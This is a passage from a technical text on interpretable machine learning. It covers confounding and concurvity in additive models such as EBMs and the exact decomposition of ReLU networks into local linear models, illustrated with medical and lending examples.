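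A model of pneumonia deaths is the best-known example of this gap between prediction and cause. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had produced one that predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

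The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

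Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and fitted an early form of the EBM to it. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 features from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. With 46 single-feature terms and ten feature pairs, it reached an AUC of 0.858. The same model without pairs reached 0.854, boosted trees 0.849, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843.

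Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the effect appeared in its own plot. Caruana and colleagues proposed that the developer either set the asthma term to zero or redraw it with a doctor's help so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero is more cautious but probably incomplete, because it gives asthmatic patients average risk when their risk without hospital care is much higher.

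They reported no AUC for the edited model, but AUC on the test set would be a poor measure of whether the edit was right. The asthmatic patients in the test set, like those in the training set, had received intensive care, so a model that no longer treats asthma as protective should predict their outcomes slightly worse. The hospital needs to know how likely a patient is to die if sent home, and the data contain little information about that for people with asthma.

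It also matters that the repair comes after fitting, because deleting the asthma column and refitting the model could let the curves of correlated features absorb part of the effect. Editing the finished curve leaves the others unchanged, though some of them may already have the same problem. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

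Some odd shapes came from how the hospitals recorded their data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no values in that range. Staff had entered normal or unmeasured rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value. A reader could mistake the flat section for a finding about normal heart rates, but a histogram of the data under each curve is enough to show such gaps.

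In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) worked with a physician to remove the asthma effect from the pneumonia model and edit its age curve. Predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, and the physician feared that very old people would be denied care as a result. The team raised the curve there to match slightly younger patients. Accuracy on 5,000 patients fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 of them, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its effect. The edit created two new false alarms among those 28 patients, a disproportionate number of whom were women. An editor should therefore measure the effect on patients in the edited range as well as on all patients.

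Lenders also edit their models so that refused applicants can understand the reasons they are given. Two data scientists told Wang and colleagues that they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this purpose. In a loan model that the team gave to seven data scientists, the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of them found this plausible, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened the rise anyway, one of them to avoid "punish[ing] people with no debt". Another of the five left it in place. Flattening the rise is a policy choice, unlike correcting a data error, and the model's documentation should record it as a policy choice.

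### When correlated features share an effect

Suppose the lender adds a fifth feature, the share of the applicant's cards that are near their limit, which closely tracks card utilisation. The refitted model might give the applicant +0.45 for each of these two features instead of +0.9 for utilisation alone. The predicted probability would still be 38%, but delinquencies, at +0.6, would now be the largest reason for refusal. Another fit might give +1.4 for utilisation and −0.5 for the new feature, which would suggest that having many cards near their limit is a good sign.

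Statisticians call this problem *concurvity*. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the perfect case as one where some functions $g_j$, not all zero, satisfy

$$c_0 + \sum_{j} g_j(x_{ij}) = 0$$

for every person $i$ in the data. Adding these functions to the fitted curves changes the curves but none of the predictions. In practice the sum is only close to zero, and the data then favour one set of curves so weakly that noise or the random starting point decides between them. The features do not even have to be correlated. In one of their tests, the second feature was the absolute value of the first. These two have no linear correlation, but a V-shaped curve for the first feature reproduces the second exactly.

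The data can still determine the combined effect of correlated features. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of housing data in which the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The sum of the two curves is well determined for homes like those in the data, but the individual curves are not. The same reasoning applies to a second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the four largest terms were the total number of past hospital stays and the numbers in the last twelve, six and three months, each contributing between 0.21 and 0.31. These counts overlap, so their total of 1.1 is probably more reliable than any of the four figures, and a doctor would do better to treat them as one reason for the prediction.

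To detect concurvity, an analyst can compute every term's contribution for every person and then correlate the contributions of each pair of features. A correlation near −1 means that two curves mostly cancel. Siems and colleagues average the absolute correlations over all $p(p-1)/2$ pairs of $p$ features:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\operatorname{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i),\,f_j(X_j)\big)\right|$$

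A second check is to refit the model several times and see which curves change. The same team trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of strongly correlated features varied widely between models. The curve for median income, which was almost uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

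They address this by penalising $R_\perp$ during training. On the California data, the penalty made the curves much more consistent but raised the root-mean-square error (RMSE, a typical size of prediction error) from about 0.58 to 0.64. They describe the loss of accuracy as small, but a 10% increase in error seems substantial. There may also be little to gain when the data are less correlated. On US census records, for example, the contributions were almost uncorrelated without any penalty.

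The penalty also stabilises the curves without making them correct. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that if two features are identical, a penalised model will keep one arbitrarily. They also generated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. A neural additive model using those three had an RMSE of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a feature that had no direct effect raised the RMSE only to 0.539, so an analyst could hardly have used predictive error to tell which feature mattered. In another test, a stronger penalty made the contributions less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

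Zhang and colleagues therefore favour showing experts several good models. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to do this for step-shaped curves. With the bins fixed, the model is just a list of step heights $\omega$. The method approximates all the lists whose loss stays below a chosen limit by an ellipsoid,

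$$(\omega-\omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega-\omega_c) \le 1$$

where $\omega_c$ is the centre and the matrix $Q$ sets how far the heights can move in each direction. For two correlated features, the ellipsoid is long in the direction that raises one curve and lowers the other. An analyst can then compute the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any model inside it. A feature with a high minimum matters in every good model of this kind, while a wide range warns against ranking the feature at all. Drawing models at random from the ellipsoid also shows whether a sudden jump appears in most of them or only in the one that the lender happened to fit.

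Error bars on a single curve help to decide whether a bump in it is real. They don't show whether one curve could be raised and another lowered with little change in the predictions, so they can't replace the correlation check. Caruana and colleagues computed error bars by refitting their model 100 times on resampled data, and the wide bars above age 90 suggested that the fall in risk after age 100 was noise. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for each curve without repeated refitting, by having the boosting procedure take a moving average of the trees instead of their sum.

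### Separating main effects from pair effects

A model with pair functions also has the ambiguity that GAMI-Net's training penalty addresses, and this one exists even when the features are independent. Take two yes-or-no features, past delinquency and high utilisation, and a model that adds 1 to the score only when both are present. Here are three ways to write that model:

| Form | Intercept | Delinquency: no, yes | High utilisation: no, yes | Pair: neither | Pair: delinquency only | Pair: utilisation only | Pair: both |
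|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Each applicant gets the same score from all three forms. But in form A a delinquency has no effect of its own, in form B it adds a full point, and in form C half a point.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule that selects form C. A pair function should contain only what the single-feature functions cannot express, so every row and column of its table must average zero. The paper's algorithm, called *purification*, moves the averages out of the table. In form A, the pair values for applicants with a delinquency are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from both values and adds it to the delinquency effect. It then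 does the same for the columns, moving −0.25 and 0.25 into the utilisation effect. Finally, it centres the delinquency effect by moving 0.25 into the intercept. Predictions don't change at any step, so purification doesn't affect accuracy.

The result depends on how the algorithm weights the averages. Form C gives all four combinations equal weight. If only 20% of applicants have high utilisation, independently of delinquency, weighting by the actual applicants makes a delinquency add 0.2 instead of 0.5. Both figures are correct averages over different populations. A lender that publishes its curves should say which population it used and check whether any conclusion changes under a second weighting.

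Purification matters most for models that do not fit the single-feature curves first. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two splits each on California house prices, and the raw map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this error. EBMs fit single-feature curves before pairs, so purification moves less from the pairs into the curves. In a model of intensive-care deaths, it hardly changed the age curve, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs. That curve also became more jagged, because the pair functions had contained noise that the plots of single features had not shown.

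This rule determines how to divide an effect between a pair function and its two single-feature curves, but not how to divide one between two correlated single features, so a purified model still needs the concurvity check.

### Different algorithms, different curves

The choice of algorithm can also change the curves. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted nine kinds of additive model, none with pairwise terms, to ten classification datasets ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions. They tuned each algorithm separately and repeated the training and testing on five random splits. The average AUC was 0.866 for the EBM, 0.865 for splines and 0.864 for FLAM, a method that penalises every step between neighbouring values. Logistic regression reached 0.853.

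Models with nearly equal scores had very different curves. In COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, a spline model (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a variant of the EBM (AUC 0.745) showed almost none. The length of a defendant's jail stay had no effect in the FLAM model but a large one in the spline model, partly because splines extrapolate confidently where there are few cases.

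The EBM variant in this comparison used only greedy rounds, while the standard EBM of the time cycled through the features in turn and showed a much larger race effect. In the greedy model, features correlated with race had probably absorbed the effect. A flat race curve is therefore weak evidence that a model treats racial groups alike. Current EBMs mix both kinds of round, so an auditor needs to know the settings that control the mix.

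Chang and colleagues also argue that greedy models make worse predictions for small groups. On the defendant data, the greedy variant's prediction loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The evidence from the census data is somewhat stronger. The greedy variant's loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

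To test which curves were correct, the researchers fitted an additive model to a real dataset and used it to generate new labels for the same people, so that the curves behind the labels were known. They then measured how closely each algorithm recovered those curves. They used five kinds of generating model on six datasets. An algorithm usually did best on labels from its own kind of model, so they compared each algorithm's worst results. On a scale where 100 is the best algorithm on a dataset and 0 the worst, FLAM averaged 54, one-split boosted trees from the XGBoost package 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. Splines also had the largest gap between their rank on AUC and their rank on recovering the curves.

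The experiment casts doubt on one of the study's examples. In intensive-care records, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they generated labels from a smooth spline model, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The explanation is firmer for a sharp drop in another curve, at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. Someone had filled in that value for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. The EBM and FLAM both captured the drop, while the spline spread it over the range from 300 to 600.

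The researchers recommend tree-based additive models overall. Their study came out of an internship at Microsoft, which develops one of these models, the EBM. Their overall ranking weights six criteria equally, and some of these reward sharp jumps. They acknowledge that they did not cover the small datasets on which the smoothness of splines may be an advantage.

A lender can check its own model with the same methods, first by fitting a spline model and an EBM and plotting their curves together above a histogram of the data. *The Quadrilateral Loss* treats a disagreement where data are plentiful as a sign that at least one fit has not converged. That seems too strict, since both can converge and still differ because they penalise different shapes, but a disagreement still shows where to look. If only the EBM has a jump, the lender can generate labels from the smooth model and refit the EBM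 to them. If the jump comes back, the original jump was not good evidence of a real change in risk.

### Simpler pair functions

All these checks only work if someone can read the plots, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that people often can't read the plots of pair functions. The heatmaps of an EBM, or of NODE-GAM, an additive model built from trees that can be trained by gradient descent, have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations. Koike thinks practitioners can't compare such a surface with expert knowledge of the subject, even though they can see every value in it.

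The Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) allows only one shape. Each of its components is a single hill or valley over two features:

$$f_k = a_k \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(u_1^2 + u_2^2)\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is the height, which is negative for a valley, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the distances from the centre along the hill's two axes, each divided by a width. The widths can differ on the two sides of the centre, and the axes can be tilted, so eight numbers describe a component once its two features are known. At the start of training, each of a component's two inputs is a weighted mixture of all features. Training gradually shifts the weight onto a single feature for each input. If both inputs end up with the same feature, the component becomes an ordinary curve. Because the result depends on the starting point, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

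A BAM with three components, fitted to data on *Titanic* passengers, is easy to check against history. One hill raises predicted survival for women in first class, a smaller hill raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse, and a valley lowers it for adults in third class. For the main comparison, Koike used 15 components and six datasets. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Model | California housing (RMSE) | Bike rentals (RMSE) | Wine quality (RMSE) | *Titanic* (AUC) | Census income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
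|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| NODE-GAM without pairs | 0.597 | 100.2 | 0.704 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 0.538 | 57.6 | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.919 | 0.832 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

Koike concludes that BAM matches additive models without pairs and approaches those with them. The first claim holds reasonably well, and on bike rentals, where interactions are strong, BAM does far better than NODE-GAM without pairs. The second claim is too favorable to BAM on two of the regression tasks, where its error is higher than that of the EBM with pairs, by 27% on California housing and 34% on bike rentals. On the three yes-or-no tasks, which most resemble lending and medicine, BAM is close to the EBM, but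 so is logistic regression. For diabetes, logistic regression has the same AUC to within 0.001 and is easier to read.

The simple shapes can also mislead in the same ways as irregular ones. A hill and a valley over the same two features can largely cancel each other out, and the components include main effects that purification would move into separate curves. Koike leaves identifiability, concurvity and monotonic shapes (those that only rise or only fall) to future work. Lenders that require monotonicity would need monotonic shapes, since a hill eventually slopes down again.

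## Rewriting a ReLU network as linear models

Anyone with the weights of an ordinary ReLU network can calculate the exact linear formula it applies to a given applicant, even though the network has no separate plot for each feature.

### From layers to one formula

Consider a network with two hidden layers. The weighted sums in the first layer are $W^{(0)}x + b^{(0)}$, where each row of the matrix $W^{(0)}$ holds one unit's weights and $b^{(0)}$ holds the constants. For a given applicant, the ReLU step amounts to multiplying each sum by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Let $D^{(1)}$ be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros. The layer's output is then

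$$h^{(1)} = D^{(1)}\left(W^{(0)}x + b^{(0)}\right)$$

The second layer treats $h^{(1)}$ in the same way, and the output layer takes one last weighted sum. Putting the layers together gives

$$\text{score} = W^{(2)}D^{(2)}\left(W^{(1)}D^{(1)}\left(W^{(0)}x + b^{(0)}\right) + b^{(1)}\right) + b^{(2)}$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one row of coefficients times $x$, plus a constant. The matrices $D^{(1)}$ and $D^{(2)}$ depend on the applicant only through the activation pattern, so everyone with the same pattern has the same coefficients. This shared formula is the *local linear model* for that pattern. For $L$ hidden layers, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give its coefficients $\tilde w$ and constant $\tilde b$ as

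$$\tilde w = W^{(L)}D^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}D^{(1)}W^{(0)}$$

$$\tilde b = b^{(L)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{(L)}D^{(L)}\cdots W^{(l)}D^{(l)}\,b^{(l-1)}$$

Each local linear model applies on an *activation region*, the set of inputs that share its pattern. A first-layer unit switches on or off where its weighted sum equals zero, which is a flat boundary in feature space (a straight line if there are two features). For a fixed first-layer pattern, the input to each second-layer unit is also linear in the features, so that unit's boundary is flat too. An activation region is therefore the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit, which makes it convex. If two applicants are in the region, so is anyone whose features lie on the straight line between theirs. The coefficients can change abruptly at the boundary between two regions, although the score is continuous there.

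Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived an equivalent result two years earlier with a method called OpenBox, which covers any network with piecewise linear activation functions, including functions with more than two pieces. They wanted an interpretation to be *exact*, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and *consistent*, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. The formulas are exact, but they guarantee consistency only within a region. Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a boundary get nearly the same score but may get quite different coefficients.

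### A network with six hidden units

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the regions with a network that has two features, a hidden layer of two units and another of four. The first-layer sums are $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of these two units, the second-layer sums are

$$h_1 + \tfrac{h_2}{4} - 0.3,\qquad \tfrac{h_1}{2} + \tfrac{h_2}{3} - 0.3,\qquad \tfrac{h_1}{3} + \tfrac{h_2}{2} - 0.3,\qquad \tfrac{h_1}{4} + h_2 - 0.3$$

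To turn this into a score, suppose that the output layer simply adds up the four second-layer units, with weights of 1 and a constant of 0. Here are the calculations for two inputs:

| | $x = (0.2,\ 0.6)$ | $x = (-0.9,\ 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer sums | 0.283, 0.566 | 0.707, −0.566 |
| Second-layer sums | 0.1243, 0.0300, 0.0771, 0.3364 | 0.4071, 0.0536, −0.0643, −0.1232 |
| Activation pattern | (1,1; 1,1,1,1) | (1,0; 1,1,0,0) |
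| Local linear model | $2.946\,x_2 - 1.2$ | $1.061\,(x_2 - x_1) - 0.6$ |
| Score | 0.568 | 0.461 |

At (0.2, 0.6) every unit is on. Increasing $x_1$ lowers the first unit's sum and raises the second's by the same amount, and the later weights are the same for both units, so $x_1$ drops out of the formula. At (−0.9, 0.1) the second unit is off, so it doesn't cancel the first unit's negative weight on $x_1$, and a higher $x_1$ lowers the score.

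Each formula is exact in its own region but doesn't describe the network elsewhere. If the scores are log-odds, the two inputs have probabilities of 64% and 61%. Applying the first formula to the second input would give a score of −0.905, or a probability of 29%.

The first formula also holds only near its own input. With $x_2$ fixed at 0.6, $x_1$ has no effect between −0.434 and 0.434. Just above 0.434, a second-layer unit switches off and the score rises by 0.53 per unit of $x_1$. Just below −0.434, a different unit switches off and the score rises at the same rate as $x_1$ falls. The curve is therefore flat in the middle and rises on both sides, which someone told only that "$x_1$ has no effect" would not expect.

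Six hidden units could form $2^6 = 64$ on/off patterns, but only 22 occur when both features lie between −1 and 1. For example, the pattern (1,0; 0,0,1,1) is impossible. When only the first unit of the first layer is on, with output $z$, the second-layer sums are $z$, $z/2$, $z/3$ and $z/4$, each minus 0.3. As $z$ grows, these units switch on in order, so the last two can't be on while the first two are off.

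The 22 regions have only 19 different formulas, because the score is always 0 in the four regions around the origin where all second-layer units are off. Since activation regions can share a formula, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) distinguishes them from *linear regions*, which can contain several activation regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of linear regions, so published counts are not always comparable.

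### How the number of regions grows

A list of 22 formulas is short enough to read, but the number of possible regions grows quickly with the size of the network. With $n$ hidden units there are at most $2^n$ patterns, which *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls the trivial bound. Geometry usually sets a lower limit. In a single hidden layer, $n$ flat cuts through a space of $d$ features produce at most

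$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. For the lender's four features, the limit is 386 regions with 10 units, 6,196 with 20 and 102,091 with 40. Each doubling of the width multiplies it by about $2^4 = 16$. With ten features instead of four, 40 units could produce about 1.2 billion regions.

Additional layers cut the existing regions again. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) quotes a limit for deep networks from *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). For two hidden layers of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$ it is

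$$\sum_{a=0}^{\min(d,\,n_1)}\binom{n_1}{a}\sum_{b=0}^{\min(d,\,n_1-a)}\binom{n_2}{b}$$

and each further layer adds another sum of the same kind. For the six-unit network, the terms for $a = 0$, 1 and 2 give 11 + 10 + 1 = 22, exactly the number that occurs. They have a simple meaning:

- If both first-layer units are on, the second layer receives two numbers that vary freely, and its four units cut a plane into at most 11 pieces.
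- If one is on, the second layer receives a single varying number, and four cuts divide a line into at most five pieces. This can happen in two ways, which makes ten.
- If both are off, the second layer receives constants, so there is only one piece.

Adding layers raises the limit on the number of regions much faster than widening them does. With four features, a single layer of 80 units allows up to about 1.7 million regions, while two layers of 40 allow up to about 10.4 billion. In general, the number of regions can grow as fast as $k^{dL}$ for $d$ features and $L$ layers of width $k$, which is exponential in both depth and the number of features.

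The order of the layers also matters, because a narrow early layer removes variation that no later layer can recover. Reversing the six-unit network, so that the layer of four comes first, raises the limit on its number of regions from 22 to 44. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* found that shallow networks can have more regions than deep ones when there are more features than hidden units.

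These limits describe the worst case. Some deep networks have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with as many parameters, according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) argues that networks close to the limit need very special weights, and that small random changes to those weights remove most of the regions. Along any straight line through the input space, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. Someone who varies one applicant's debt ratio and follows the score should therefore cross relatively few formulas, though this is less helpful to an auditor who needs the complete list. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting the regions is NP-hard with just one hidden layer, so no known method is fast for every network.

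### Unwrapping a trained network

Sudjianto and colleagues consider it unrealistic and unnecessary to examine every possible pattern, so they list only the regions that contain training data. Their procedure, *unwrapping*, works as follows:

1. Run every training case through the network and record which hidden units are on.
2. Group the cases that have identical patterns.
3. For each group, calculate $\tilde w$ and $\tilde b$ from the network's weights.
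4. Record the size of the group, its average outcome, and how well its formula predicts within the group and across the whole training set. Sort the groups by size.

The list can't be longer than the training set, however many regions the network has, but it can come close. A network trained on FICO's contest data had almost as many formulas as borrowers. Because step 3 doesn't fit anything to the cases in a group, even a group with one borrower gets an exact formula for the network. But one borrower is not enough evidence that the formula predicts well for similar people.

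The list covers every past borrower, but a new applicant may fall in a region that it leaves out. The lender can still calculate that applicant's formula from the network, but nobody has reviewed the formula and no data from past borrowers supports it. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, measured how often this happens. For a network with one layer of eight units, trained on a large diabetes survey, the test cases occupied 14 regions, all of which also contained training cases. For a three-layer network that classified emails as spam, 235 of the 507 regions with test cases contained no training cases, so at least a quarter of the roughly 920 test emails fell outside the list. A lender that relies on an unwrapped list should keep the original network and flag every applicant whose pattern is new.

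The figures in step 4 can also be misread. *ReLU Neural Network*, part of the documentation for the Python toolbox PiML, which includes unwrapping, gives an example from credit-card defaults. The largest group has 5,153 training cases, of whom 10.6% defaulted. Its formula has an AUC of 0.584 within the group and 0.735 across the whole training set. The documentation concludes that a simpler model, such as logistic regression, may be good enough. The high global AUC supports this, but the low local AUC doesn't show that the formula is bad for its own group. If the borrowers in a group resemble each other, they will be harder for any model to rank than a mixed population.

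### Plots of the local linear models

Hundreds of formulas are too many to read one by one, so Sudjianto and colleagues plot them together. A *local linear profile* does this for one feature, such as late payments. It draws each local linear model as a line whose slope is the model's coefficient for that feature, and a second panel shows where the cases in the model's region lie. The plot usually includes only the models with the largest groups of cases, for example the top 30.

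With only one feature, the regions are intervals that don't overlap, and the lines follow the bends of a single curve. With several features, many lines can cover the same value of a feature. Two applicants with three late payments each may be in different regions because their debt ratios differ, and a fourth late payment may then raise one score more than the other. An additive model without pairwise terms would give both the same increase. The plot also moves each line up or down so that it averages zero over its own group. It therefore shows slopes correctly but not levels, so a reader can't add heights from several plots to get a score, as they could with an additive model.

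A *parallel coordinate plot* shows all the features together, with a vertical axis for each. Each local linear model is a jagged line that crosses every axis at the height of that feature's coefficient. If all the lines cross the late-payments axis well above zero, more late payments raise the score in every plotted region. If some cross above zero and others below, the effect either changes direction as the number of late payments rises or depends on other features. If nearly all cross close to zero, the lender may be able to drop the feature.

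The plot can reveal a violation of a monotonicity rule but can't show that there are none. A single negative coefficient for late payments shows that predicted risk falls somewhere as late payments increase. Positive coefficients throughout the plot don't rule out violations in regions without data or in regions the analyst left out. Sudjianto and colleagues omit groups that contain one case or only one outcome, which made up 98% of the groups in the FICO data.

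They also rank features by a single number, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{P} n_P\left(\tilde w_j^{P}\right)^2$$

where $n_P$ is the number of training cases with pattern $P$ and $\tilde w_j^P$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ there. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling out, and large groups count for more. But the ranking depends on the units of measurement. If the lender records the debt ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage, an equivalent network has a coefficient 100 times as large and a squared coefficient 10,000 times as large. The features need a common scale before anyone compares them, and the same goes for the parallel coordinate plot.

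As in the lender's four-weight regression, the feature with the largest coefficient may not make the largest contribution (the coefficient times the feature's value). For one borrower in the credit-card example, the repayment feature `PAY_1` has the largest coefficient, but `PAY_3` contributes most when PiML measures each feature's value relative to that feature's average.

### One case at a time

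If the lender only needs to explain individual decisions, it can skip the list of linear models. ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), the method of Barua and colleagues, runs one case through the network, records its activation pattern and multiplies the matrices. This gives the same formula as unwrapping, and the computation grows linearly with the number of layers. The method also identifies which hidden units contribute most to a prediction.

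Barua and colleagues repeated their explanations 50 times with different random seeds. Re3's feature rankings never changed, because Re3 calculates them from fixed weights with no random step. On the spam data, the average correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME's rankings and 0.51 for SHAP's. This test doesn't show whether Re3's explanations would stay the same after retraining, which changes the weights and the regions.

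Two of Re3's outputs are less exact than the formula. Re3 converts each feature's contribution to the score into a contribution to the probability using the slope of the probability curve at that case. This is approximate because the curve bends. Re3 also reports how far a case is from the nearest region boundary, to show how much the case's features can change before the formula stops applying. For each hidden unit, the published calculation divides the unit's sum by the size of its incoming weights, which gives the correct distance for first-layer units. For later units, it gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, which generally differs from a distance in the original features. Dividing by the size of the unit's combined weights on the original features would correct this.

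### Splitting a formula into paths

A local linear model gives a feature's net effect, which can hide large opposing effects. In the six-unit network at (0.2, 0.6), $x_1$ has a coefficient of −1.473 through the first layer's first unit and +1.473 through its second unit. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) separate such effects in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. A simple path runs through one hidden unit in each layer, and its coefficient for each input is the product of the weights from that input to the output. For each input, the coefficients of all the paths whose units are all on add up to the local linear model's coefficient.

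In one example from Lim and colleagues, the local linear model at (1, 4) is $-2x_1 + 5$, which gives a score of 3. One path contributes $-x_1 + x_2$ and a second contributes $-x_1 - x_2 + 4$, so $x_2$ raises the score through the first path and lowers it by the same amount through the second. Lim and colleagues consider the combined formula a mixed message. They prefer to explain the positive prediction by the first path alone, where $x_2$ raises the score.

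That would be a poor reason to give a rejected loan applicant, who may act on it. In this region, changing $x_2$ doesn't change the score, and the chosen path with its constant gives 4 instead of 3. Only the full set of paths describes the network exactly. Selecting paths makes more sense for images, where nobody needs to change the input in response to the explanation. Lim and colleagues tested the method only on images. For a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When they added pixels to an image in order of importance, the method scored 0.936, compared with 0.883 for the contributions from the full local linear model (higher is better).

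### Turning the network into a decision tree

Unwrapping produces formulas but doesn't show how the network assigns people to them. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that shows these assignments as a tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the local linear model for the resulting pattern. A complete tree for the six-unit network would have 64 leaves. RENTT builds only the branches that the data use, which makes it far faster than an earlier method that builds many more. But Monke and colleagues, extrapolating from smaller networks, estimate that it would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 hidden units. As with unwrapping, a new applicant may need a branch that isn't there, and the software must then use the original network to add it.

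The tree is exact for the data used to build it, but it isn't as readable as an ordinary decision tree. An ordinary tree might test whether an applicant has more than two late payments. RENTT's tests use weighted sums of all the features, and these sums change from branch to branch. In the six-unit network, if both first-layer units are on, the next test is whether $1.25x_2 - 0.75x_1$ exceeds 0.424. If only the first is on, the test is whether $x_2 - x_1$ exceeds 0.424. With 20 features and 80 hidden units, the path for one applicant could involve 80 tests with 20 weights each. Monke and colleagues say that the trees are too complex to understand, and they summarise them by each feature's coefficient and contribution.

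Their summary of the whole model loses information in the tree because it averages the coefficients over regions, giving a region with one person as much weight as a region with a thousand. Opposite slopes can also cancel out. When Monke and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of a number, its two formulas had slopes of −1 and +1, which average to 0, as if the feature had no effect. They describe RENTT's importance values as the "ground truth" and report that LIME and SHAP differ from them substantially. In the absolute-value example, however, most of the gap between SHAP and RENTT came from their different baselines. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average prediction, while RENTT measures them relative to the constant in the local formula. Disagreement with RENTT is therefore not enough to show that SHAP is wrong.

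The trees showed that some of the networks were more complicated than necessary, because they used a single linear formula for all their data. A lender that discovered this could switch to logistic regression without changing any predictions on that data. A tree with many leaves is still exact, but it is hard to read. *REALM* (2026) describes the exact regions as too fine-grained to interpret and instead groups activation patterns into a few larger regimes, where a simple model only approximates the network.

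## Reducing a ReLU network to a few linear models

Unwrapping a network always gives exact formulas, but sometimes it gives almost one per person. Sudjianto and colleagues found this with the data from FICO's 2018 contest, which cover 9,871 home-equity credit lines and have 35 features after preprocessing. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on 80% of the cases, about 7,900. It reached a test AUC of 0.798 and unwrapped into 7,423 local linear models. The regions of 98.2% of these models contained a single case or several cases with the same outcome.

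### Exact formulas with little evidence behind them

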